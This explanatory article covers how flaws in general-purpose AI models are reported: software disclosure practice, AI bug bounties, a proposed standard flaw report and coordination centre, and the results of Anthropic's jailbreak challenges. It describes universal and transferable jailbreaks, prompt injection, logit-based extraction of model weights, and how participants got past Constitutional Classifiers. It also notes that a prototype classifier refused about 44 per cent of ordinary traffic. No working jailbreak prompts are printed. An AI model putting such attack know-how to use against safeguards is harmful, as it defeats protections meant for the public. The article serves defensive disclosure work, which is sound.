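# Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI models: bug bounties, standard reports and notice to every affected developer

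## What a model flaw is, and how software makers handle reported bugs

In flaw reporting, people outside an AI company tell the company, or a body that can reach it, that one of its models misbehaves. It mainly concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take requests on almost any subject and which other firms build into their own products. Developers test these models before release, but Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers cannot foresee every problem. Academics, security researchers and ordinary users find some of the problems that testers miss, but their findings help only if they reach someone who can act on them.

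For more than three decades, the software industry has handled bug reports from outsiders through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a bug privately, the maker fixes it, and the details become public afterwards. Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have adopted parts of this process for models. Some companies pay for reports of model flaws, and researchers have proposed a standard report and shared channels for sending it. How well this process works for AI depends on how closely a model resembles a program.

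### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred or anyone meant harm | A chatbot recommends drug doses although its maker's policy forbids it |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | Nurses at a clinic begin copying the chatbot's doses into patients' charts without checking them |
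| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | An email assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's message, so the stranger could make it forward private mail |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A patient takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and falls ill |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards | A chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a specially written prompt gets the explanation |
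| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works on many kinds of harmful request to one model | The same prompt also gets that chatbot to help with explosives and malware |
| Transferable jailbreak | A jailbreak that works on models from more than one developer | The prompt also works on a rival company's chatbot |

The definitions of flaw, hazard and incident follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a form that can send one flaw report to many recipients. The paper describes both hazards and vulnerabilities as conditions that may lead to an incident, with safety engineers using the first term and security engineers the second. The table uses the narrower security sense of vulnerability, which involves an attacker, because an attacker's presence affects how a report is handled. A security team will recognise the over-obedient email assistant as its responsibility,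 but the forbidden drug doses involve no attacker, so a reporting channel that accepts only vulnerabilities would not accept them.

An earlier definition gives the developer more say over what counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", so a reporter has to show that the model departed from its developer's own description of it. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of an implicit policy, so a reporter can argue that a rule applied even though the company never wrote it down.

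Longpre and colleagues use "universal" for flaws that can affect many AI systems at once, which are "transferable" in the table's terms. Universality and transferability, as the table uses the words, are independent, since a prompt could defeat every safeguard of one chatbot and fail on all the others.

### Model flaws and the bugs that models find

AI models now also find many bugs in ordinary software. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that the volume of bug reports produced with AI was overwhelming software maintainers. A model flaw is a fault in the model itself, whereas these bugs are in the software the model examined. The usual process for handling software bugs therefore still applies to them, though it is under strain.

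AI companies also have ordinary software bugs, such as a flaw in a chatbot's website that exposes other customers' accounts. Cattell and colleagues include in this class the bug reports on widely used machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and the infrastructure flaws that OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty covered.

### From private report to public credit

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) recorded the group's experience in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which the group keeps up to date as a web edition. The guide describes disclosure as a process in which everyone who knows of a bug keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until the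 answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published guidance for software makers on handling reported bugs. Both documents describe much the same sequence.

**Private report.** The finder sends the maker a description of the bug, usually with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the bug is real. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests that the maker reply within a fixed time, such as two to three business days. It also advises keeping these reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook or accidentally leak them.

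During triage, the maker's analysts check whether the report is accurate and in scope, then rank it against the others by risk. Many reports fail at this stage, some because they leave out what an analyst needs to reproduce the problem and others because they describe a bug the maker already knows about.

The finder and the maker agree on an **embargo**, a period during which they keep the bug secret. Cattell and colleagues describe 90 days as a standard period, though the parties can negotiate. CISA and its partners warn against long embargoes, because an attacker may find the same bug independently and because each additional person who knows about it could leak it. More than one finder independently discovered Heartbleed, a serious bug made public in 2014. In the confusion, it received two identifying numbers, one of which the authorities later withdrew.

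**Fix.** The maker writes and tests a patch and, ideally, has the finder confirm that it works. CISA advises makers to look for other bugs of the same class while fixing the reported one.

The maker publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the cause, the severity and the remedy. It includes a CVE number so that everyone can refer to the same bug. The number identifies the bug in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which the MITRE Corporation manages. CERT/CC discourages silent fixes, in which a maker repairs a bug without mentioning it, because customers are far less likely to install an update when they do not know what it is for.

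The advisory credits the researcher by name, if the researcher agrees. Customers still have to install the patch, which can take much longer than writing it.

Looking for a weakness in someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws, so researchers take a legal risk. Makers can reduce that risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or punish people who test in good faith and within stated rules. For example, the *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of the US registry for .gov web addresses treats research that follows the policy as authorised, rules out legal action over it, and states how long researchers should wait before they publish.

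None of these steps requires payment. A disclosure programme is a standing channel for reports, and many offer only thanks and credit. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that also pays, in the words of Security Magazine, for "valid and impactful findings". Bounties usually come with a document that lists what qualifies, and a company may run one itself or hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. CISA and its partners tell makers to check that a platform's terms do not use non-disclosure agreements to prevent disclosure. CERT/CC noted in its original guide that bounties serve one vendor at a time, so a bug that affects many vendors still needs someone to coordinate them.

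### When many vendors share a bug

CERT/CC does its most distinctive work on bugs of this kind. Its *Multiparty CVD*, a chapter of the web guide, separates vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products contain the same faulty component, such as a shared software library. The library's maker writes one fix, and everyone downstream eventually adopts it. In a horizontal chain, many vendors have independently made the same mistake or faithfully implemented a faulty standard, and each must write its own fix.

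Horizontal cases can be very large. CERT/CC found more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to protect their encrypted connections properly, and it dealt with thousands of vendors. A set of bugs from 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, remains among the most complex cases the group has handled.

Coordinating a response gets harder as more parties join, partly because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Among *N* parties there are (*N*² − *N*)/2 pairs, so five parties make 10 pairs and ten parties make 45. If everyone writes to everyone, the process soon breaks down. CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* explains that the group acted for years as a hub, holding a separate conversation with each vendor, which kept secrets well but made the coordinator a bottleneck. CERT/CC now uses a shared platform called VINCE, where it opens a private discussion board for each case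 and invites the reporter and the vendors it believes to be affected. They work out the response together, before and after publication, while CERT/CC moderates.

VINCE has not removed the human problems. Some vendors never join, and if the platform fails, so does coordination. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) list older worries, including "Who do we notify?", "Who did we miss?" and vendors with conflicting disclosure policies. A coordinator will almost always either overlook someone or make vendors with a finished patch wait for slower ones.

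A transferable jailbreak looks like a horizontal case because no upstream supplier can issue one repair, so each developer has to strengthen its own model. CERT/CC calls horizontal cases rare in software, but they may be common among general-purpose models. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones.

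### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

The best-known measurement of how publishing a vulnerability affects the time vendors take to patch it comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used data on vulnerabilities from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a security information service. They analyzed the data with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor who has not yet released a patch will do so at a given moment. Publication raised that chance by nearly two and a half times.

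To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of patching a secret bug on any given day, so the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, the average wait falls to 40 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe bugs, that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors were slower with bugs that CERT had not disclosed. The last result suggests that a respected coordinator puts extra pressure on vendors, although CERT may simply have handled the bugs that vendors cared about most. A second public data set gave consistent results.

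The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, disputed the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. It replotted the study's records, which cover 2001 to 2003, as a survival curve showing how long bugs of each kind stayed unpatched. The published estimate deserves more weight because it comes from a hazard model, which can adjust for differences in bug severity and vendor speed that a raw curve lumps together. However, the estimate measures how quickly vendors released patches and does not directly measure how many attackers used the published details in the meantime. The result supports setting a credible deadline more strongly than it supports publishing everything at once.

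### Where models fit badly

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), several of them from CERT/CC, examined how well this system fits models. They imagined that flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE numbers like other bugs. They could answer some of the questions this raised, but thought others might need a new paradigm of vulnerability management. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. CERT had published a note on a technique for fooling Cylance's malware detector, but the technique got no CVE number.

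A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, whereas a conventional bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the steps in the report. A single screenshot of a forbidden answer doesn't show whether the prompt draws it three times in a hundred or every time. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports to state how often the bad output appears.

A model's specification can also allow for some errors. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose maker promises to miss no more than one malicious file in ten. If a customer reports a hundred missed files, the maker can't tell whether the detector has broken that promise without knowing how many malicious files it caught. A report describing an easy, repeatable way to get any malicious file past the detector would be valuable.

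The line between an exploited model and an unexploited one is also unclear. An attacker either gains control of a server or doesn't, but a jailbreak may produce a vague outline, a recipe with errors, or a complete and correct answer. The triage team has to decide where on that scale a breach begins.

A programmer can often trace a software bug to particular lines and change them, but fixing a model flaw may require retraining the model, altering its design or narrowing its stated purpose. A later version can also bring the old flaw back, which is why Cattell and colleagues want developers to retest accepted reports periodically. The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. This makes outside checking hard, because users often cannot tell which version answered them, and the person who found a flaw can no longer reproduce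 it after a change. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall or patch the copies already in circulation.

Software makers and researchers mostly agree on what counts as a security breach, such as strangers being able to read customers' files. What counts as a flaw in a model depends much more on the maker's own policy. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation of its intended use, with a model from the French company Mistral, which was sparsely described and meant as raw material for other systems. The same offensive answer could be a reportable flaw in Llama 2 but not in the Mistral model. The company therefore judges reports about its own model and has an incentive to write a policy that promises little. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to hear appeals, which could review the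 company's confidential data before ruling.

It can be unclear who should receive a report. CERT/CC once published a note warning that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can be made to misclassify by certain inputs. Its staff then had to work out whom to notify. The method's inventors had not deployed it in anyone's product, and there was no list of the developers who had. When a jailbreak works on several well-known chatbots, the main developers are easy to identify, but the firms that have built those models into their own products without publicizing it are not.

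## 2023 to early 2025: no route for model flaws, and a proposed standard report

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's public release. The company offered $200 for a minor finding and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one, and the platform Bugcrowd handled the reports and payments. TechTarget instead gave a range of $200 to $6,500 per flaw, with a maximum of $20,000 per researcher. The bounty covered OpenAI's website, ChatGPT and the company's API, through which other firms' programs use its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Could Earn up to $20,000 Uncovering ChatGPT Vulnerabilities* reported that more than ten submissions had been paid soon after the launch and that participants could not publish their findings.

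OpenAI's bug bounty program did not pay for jailbreaks. Its rules, reproduced in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*, excluded issues related to the content of prompts and answers and listed jailbreaks as the first example. The only exception was for prompts that also had a security effect OpenAI could verify directly. A prompt that exposed another customer's conversations would presumably have qualified, while one that only got ChatGPT to write malware would not. Researchers could still report jailbreaks through a separate form, without payment, and OpenAI's staff would use the reports to improve the model.

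SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quoted OpenAI's reason for excluding model safety issues: "Model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program". The rules added that such issues often need substantial research. Repairs often do, but a company can pay for a useful report before it has a fix. Cattell and colleagues cite Twitter's 2021 bounty for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped its users' photos. They also note that Microsoft's AI bounty, much like OpenAI's, excluded prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, unless the attack reached other users' private information. OpenAI has kept its exclusion, and its later *Safety Bug Bounty* still leaves out jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on some kinds of harm.

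### Researchers who notified the companies themselves

OpenAI's form was of limited use to someone whose jailbreak also worked on Google's and Anthropic's chatbots. In July 2023 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profit Center for AI Safety had such jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, presents the team's method for producing them automatically. The team developed the jailbreaks on open-weight models and found that they also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

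The jailbreaks worked less often on GPT-4 than on the older GPT-3.5, and very rarely on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that similarity between models explained part of the difference, because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models they used, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. But the jailbreaks also sometimes worked on Bard and Claude, which probably differ a good deal from Vicuna in design and training. A researcher who finds such a flaw therefore cannot rely on a model's ancestry alone to decide which developers to notify.

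Shortly before publishing, the team notified the organisations that hosted the closed models. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard "earlier in the week", and the paper came out on Thursday 27 July. The companies had a few days' notice, whereas software researchers commonly allow 90 days.

Zou and colleagues defended publishing their method by arguing that it was simple, that similar techniques were already in print, and that any determined team would find it. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, they judged that publication would add little harm for the time being. They withheld some of their prompts, according to Metz.

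A longer embargo would probably have achieved little. The notice gave the companies time to block the exact prompts in the paper, as Fast Company Middle East pointed out, but it did not let them stop this type of attack. Kolter told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone could produce as many new prompts as they liked. Researchers had spent nearly a decade on a similar weakness in image recognition without fixing it. Anthropic replied that it was looking for countermeasures, OpenAI thanked the researchers, and Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails. None of the statements Metz quotes includes a date for a fix.

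*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of flaw, which leaked part of the model itself. A language model's last step multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, with *l* rows and *h* columns, to score each of the *l* tokens (words or parts of words) that it could write next. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, while the paper gives values of *h* from 4,096 to 8,192 for Meta's LLaMA models. Since every set of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns, anyone who collects more than *h* sets can count how many are independent of one another. That count equals *h*, which companies often keep secret. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the true value of *h*. The same scores also reveal the table of weights, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

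The attack cost $4 on OpenAI's ada model and $12 on babbage. The team estimated that the full table would cost about $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5 and about $8,000 for another.

Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable about their attack. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable to it, because a variant might work there. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights from its models, and deleted the data after OpenAI confirmed the results. At OpenAI's request, the paper omits the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, but it gives those of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had already retired.

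The team held the paper until the affected services had defences in place. It tested models available on 1 January 2024 and published the paper that March, by which time OpenAI and Google had both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Such changes don't require retraining a model. For example, the attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use two optional API settings in the same request, so one defence was to forbid the combination.

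This case went about as well as a software disclosure could, and the authors were unusually well placed to know whom to contact, since nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The vulnerability would not have stayed secret indefinitely, because another team, Finlayson and colleagues, found it at about the same time.

Several of the same researchers had earlier found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the researchers reported it privately to OpenAI and published only after 90 days. Between 2023 and early 2024, each team with serious findings chose its own terms, waiting a few days, 90 days, or as long as the defences took before publishing.

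Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) reported in August that technology companies had no standard way to accept findings about their AI products from well-meaning hackers. Many of the reports they did receive described problems that were hard to exploit at scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that could trick a model into sharing data.

### Judging a flaw against the developer's own description

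In February 2024, Cattell and colleagues published a process for sorting reports of model flaws, which they called coordinated flaw disclosure. Software disclosure relies on one definition of a vulnerability for every product. What counts as a flaw in a model depends on what its developer intended, so this process begins with the developer writing down that intent.

Each developer would extend its model card, the published document that describes a model's uses and limits. An "intent" section would state the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, such as a limit of one missed file in ten for a malware detector. A "scope" section would list known weaknesses that the developer could not or did not plan to fix within the next year. Researchers could then check a finding against the card before reporting it.

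The reporter would send a set of inputs with the model's outputs, explain how these contradict the card, and state whether the error is a one-off or systematic. The developer would first check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour is in scope and breaches the stated intent. It could also object that the samples are unrepresentative. A reporter who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to the independent panel.

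If a software maker rejects a bug report, the finder can publish the steps so that others can see the bug for themselves. Statistical claims are harder to settle in public. Suppose a company promises that its image generator depicts each profession with the same share of women as in real life, and a reporter sends 50 pictures of engineers, all men. If women make up 15 per cent of engineers, an accurate generator would produce 50 men in a row about three times in ten thousand. The pictures are strong evidence if they were the first 50 the reporter made, but worthless if the reporter picked them from several thousand. The company may have data that would settle the question but not want to publish it. It could also reject a sound report by citing internal figures that no outsider can check. The panel's confidential review is meant for such cases.

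A developer could still avoid most reports by promising very little, so Cattell and colleagues proposed a "common use" clause. If enough people adopt a general-purpose model for some task, that task enters the card whether or not the developer planned for it. If enough of a chatbot's users asked it about their taxes, for instance, bad tax answers would become reportable. They left the threshold open, writing only of "X%" of users or "Y" deployments. Developers would contest that number hardest because it determines how much they have to answer for. Cattell and colleagues also suggested a shared catalogue of common uses that any developer could refer to.

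They arranged a trial for August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants would receive a detailed card for the model under test and prepare statistically valid reports with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Safety Institute. The developers would respond, and independent experts would settle disputes. *To Err is AI* (2024) documents the event. The organisers opened by telling a session that the hackers would fail to find flaws in the Open Language Model (OLMo). They had deliberately given little direction, hoping for unexpected ideas. They met technical, legal and ethical difficulties. Because the organisers had invited the reports, the event could give little evidence of how a company would treat an unwelcome one.

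### *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*

Cattell and colleagues dealt mostly with disputes between one reporter and one developer. In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, addressed the wider problem of getting a report to everyone affected. A summary by Longpre and co-author Appel lists 24 organisations whose staff took part, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

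First-party evaluation is done by a developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with no contract. Companies have relied on the first two. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* calls this inadequate because many flaws appear only when millions of people are using a model.

Third parties had little guidance on what to report, when, or to whom. As a result, Longpre and Appel say, many researchers report nothing, and others tell one developer and leave out the rest. "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West," Longpre said in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, adding that some people post their methods of breaking safeguards on social media. The paper proposes a standard report for people who find flaws, a disclosure programme at each developer with legal protection for researchers,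 and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

### The report, filled in

Longpre and Appel list what a flaw report requires: the system, timestamps, a description, steps for reproducing the flaw, the policies it violates, and tags. For flaws in a model's answers, they recommend adding how often the flaw occurs. The form fills in some fields automatically on submission and leaves others optional.

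The table fills in these fields for an invented flaw. Fern, a chatbot from an imaginary company called Fernhill, is supposed to answer people in the language they write in. When someone writes in Welsh to ask for a recipe, Fern sometimes replies in English.

| Field | Example entry | Use in triage |
|---|---|---|
| System | Fern 3, through the public website, from an account in Wales | Analysts know which model to test and by which route |
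| Timestamps | Tests on 14 February 2025, 09:00 to 11:30; report sent on 15 February | Fernhill can work out which version was running, even if it has since updated Fern |
| Description | Fern answers some Welsh recipe requests in English | Analysts can judge the seriousness quickly and spot duplicates |
| Reproduction | A file of 200 Welsh recipe requests, with Fern's answers | Analysts can repeat the test, then run it again after a fix |
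| Frequency | 46 of 200 recipe requests drew English answers, against 2 of 200 Welsh requests on other subjects | Analysts can tell a systematic fault from an occasional slip |
| Policy violated | Fernhill's help page promises replies in the user's language | Fernhill can see which of its own rules the answers break |
| Tags | Language; low severity; also seen on another company's model | Staff can put the report in the right queue and see who else may need it |

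The frequency entry prevents the common mistake of closing a report of a real flaw because a few tries did not reproduce it. Fern gets 23 per cent of the recipe requests wrong, so an analyst who tries three of them, once each, has about a 46 per cent chance (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77) of seeing only Welsh answers. After ten tries, the chance of missing the flaw falls to about 7 per cent.

With 200 requests, the true rate probably lies between 17 and 29 per cent, which is precise enough to act on. The second figure, 2 in 200, suggests that recipes are the trigger and that Fern otherwise handles Welsh well. If Fernhill changes the model and the same file then produces two or three English answers, the fix has probably worked.

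The system field needs more detail than a model's name. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted in mid-2025 said they offer each model through many products, and need to know the version, the means of access and the user's location, since local law can matter. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Claude's chat website appeared to screen prompts with a filter that its API lacked, so the same prompt could fail on one and succeed on the other. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, because that affects how quickly they must act.

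The paper pairs the report with a checklist meant to show that testers are working in good faith. Carlini and colleagues had already done roughly what such rules would require. They asked permission before extracting weights, deleted what they had taken, and told other services that might be exposed. The Fern tester would have less to worry about, since a few hundred recipe requests put nobody's data at risk. Even so, sending them with a script might breach a ban on automated use in Fernhill's terms of service.

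### Disclosure programmes with legal protection

Longpre and Appel give two examples of terms of service that can deter testers: bans on "reverse engineering" and on "automatic data collection". A company may have written them with competitors in mind, but read broadly, they also cover a researcher who runs the same prompt 200 times to measure how often it fails. The paper therefore offers safe-harbour wording for developers to adopt. A developer would commit to taking no legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its rules for testers, so researchers would not have to prove good intentions first.

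A developer's promise does not bind other companies or public prosecutors, and a promise only not to sue would still let the developer close a researcher's account. HackerOne, whose staff were among the paper's co-authors, has also sought legal protection for researchers. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that it supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security researchers to people who test AI.

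Many companies offered only an email address for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel also recommend an interface through which researchers can report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. They say the published policy should cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, which would include the jailbreaks that OpenAI had excluded in 2023.

Developers could also pay for reports, and the paper includes a design for flaw bounties. Cohen and Sherrets strongly support this and point to HackerOne's work with Anthropic, though HackerOne makes money by running such programmes. A broad bounty would attract more of the weak reports that Axios described. The standard report's frequency and reproduction fields would make these easier to reject, but someone at the company would still have to read them.

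### A centre for flaws that several models share

A reporting programme at one company does not help its competitors. Longpre and Appel therefore propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive standard reports and send them to everyone with a part in fixing the flaw, including suppliers of training data, model developers, sites that host or distribute models, app makers and government agencies. The public would see the report last, after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

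Transferable flaws are the main reason for having a single body set the date, because no affected company is well placed to choose it for the others. Suppose a serious jailbreak works on both Fern and Tarn, a rival chatbot, and Fernhill needs 10 days to block it while Tarn's maker needs 60. If Fernhill announces its fix on day 10, anyone who reads the announcement can try the same method on Tarn for the next 50 days. If both wait until day 60, Fernhill's customers go without an explanation for 50 days, and the flaw has longer to leak.

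The centre would also have to decide who receives each report. Organisations could subscribe to tags, such as a type of flaw or the name of a model they had built into a product, and the centre would then send them every report with those tags. In the Fern example, the tester has also found that Tarn answered in English in 30 of 200 requests. Fernhill and Tarn's maker would receive the report because it names their models, and so would a cookery website that runs on Fern and has subscribed to that name. A third chatbot that failed only once in 200 requests would not be tagged, so its maker would receive the report only if it had subscribed to language flaws in general. In the system that Longpre and colleagues built later, tagging a model as affected automatically adds its developer to the recipients.

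When CERT/CC issued its warning about machine-learning classifiers, it had no list of developers to notify. Subscription would ease this problem, because firms that had built a model into a product without saying so could sign up themselves. But an attacker could also subscribe to jailbreak reports and receive working methods before anyone had blocked them. The centre would need to check who its subscribers were and send the full details of a dangerous flaw only to those who could help repair it. Its records would also attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues list this among the dangers of centralising flaw reports, and their later system does not store reports centrally.

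In March 2025 the centre was only a proposal, and nobody had tested whether competing developers would accept its deadlines. A researcher who wanted to warn several rival companies still had to contact each one, as Zou's and Carlini's teams had done. Companies also still needed to adopt the safe-harbour wording. The standard report, however, drew on existing work at the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database and MITRE, and Anthropic had already run a bounty for model flaws with HackerOne.

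A working form followed in the summer of 2026, when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration version that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). That August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

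## 2024 to 2026: bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI declined to pay for jailbreaks in 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This was a more workable test for payment than whether the chatbot had written something it shouldn't have.

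### From invitation to payment

Anthropic and OpenAI have run these bounties in much the same way. Researchers apply, and the company invites those it considers skilled and trustworthy, because they will be trying to get weapons information out of a model. They get access to a model with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic has often used safeguards it had not yet released to the public, which gave it a chance to fix flaws before anyone could exploit them.

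All participants receive the same list of forbidden questions, usually five to ten on chemical or biological weapons. They look for one prompting method that gets a detailed answer to every question. Graders compare the answers with those of a model that has no safeguards, and the company pays according to the result.

The bounties demand a complete set of answers because Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, worry most about people without scientific training, who could not tell a right answer from a wrong one and would need help at almost every stage of making a weapon. Based on the best participant in their test, they assume that such a person would get a detailed answer at 60 per cent of the stages and a partial answer at the rest. If a project has ten independent stages, the chance of a detailed answer at all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6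 per cent. They offer this only as an illustration. But someone with seven good answers from Claude might find the other three in a library or get them from another company's chatbot.

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial success, and payments rose with the number of questions answered, but its announcement of the results led with the fact that no one had fully succeeded.

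### Anthropic's prototype

Participants in the 2024 programme attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers that check requests to Claude and its answers. Anthropic trained them on examples that a model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. For example, the list permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

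About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, scored most of the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and calibrated with a survey in which 69 participants reported their own hours. People may overstate their hours, so the true total could be lower.

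The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, a version of the model without safety training wrote sample answers, and another model turned their main points into a checklist. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the sample answers did on average. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their answers had passed and then try once more.

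HackerOne received 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes.

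One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Since the classifier had worked, the company did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. A real attacker would still have received the answers, so the result is stronger evidence about the classifiers than about the whole system.

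The grading also gave some answers too much credit. Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports and found many answers that had earned points on the checklist without giving usable instructions. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so the choice of a single question could decide whether a jailbreak counted as universal.

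The prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a milder version, focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test it stopped more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, against 14 per cent for Claude alone. The test used a fixed collection of attempts, however, so it did not measure how well the system resists people who adapt their attempts to win money.

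### The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge, described in Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

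Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. By the end, 339 participants had held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Exactly 339 people also passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out those who tried and passed none.

Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four, one of which was a team of two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the four used several separate jailbreaks.

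| Winner | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak | $20,000 |
| Valen Tagliabue | Passed all eight levels first, with several jailbreaks | $10,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Passed all eight levels with a borderline-universal jailbreak, which needed substantial changes for some questions | Part of a further $25,000 |
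| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels with several jailbreaks | Part of the same $25,000 |

In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness.

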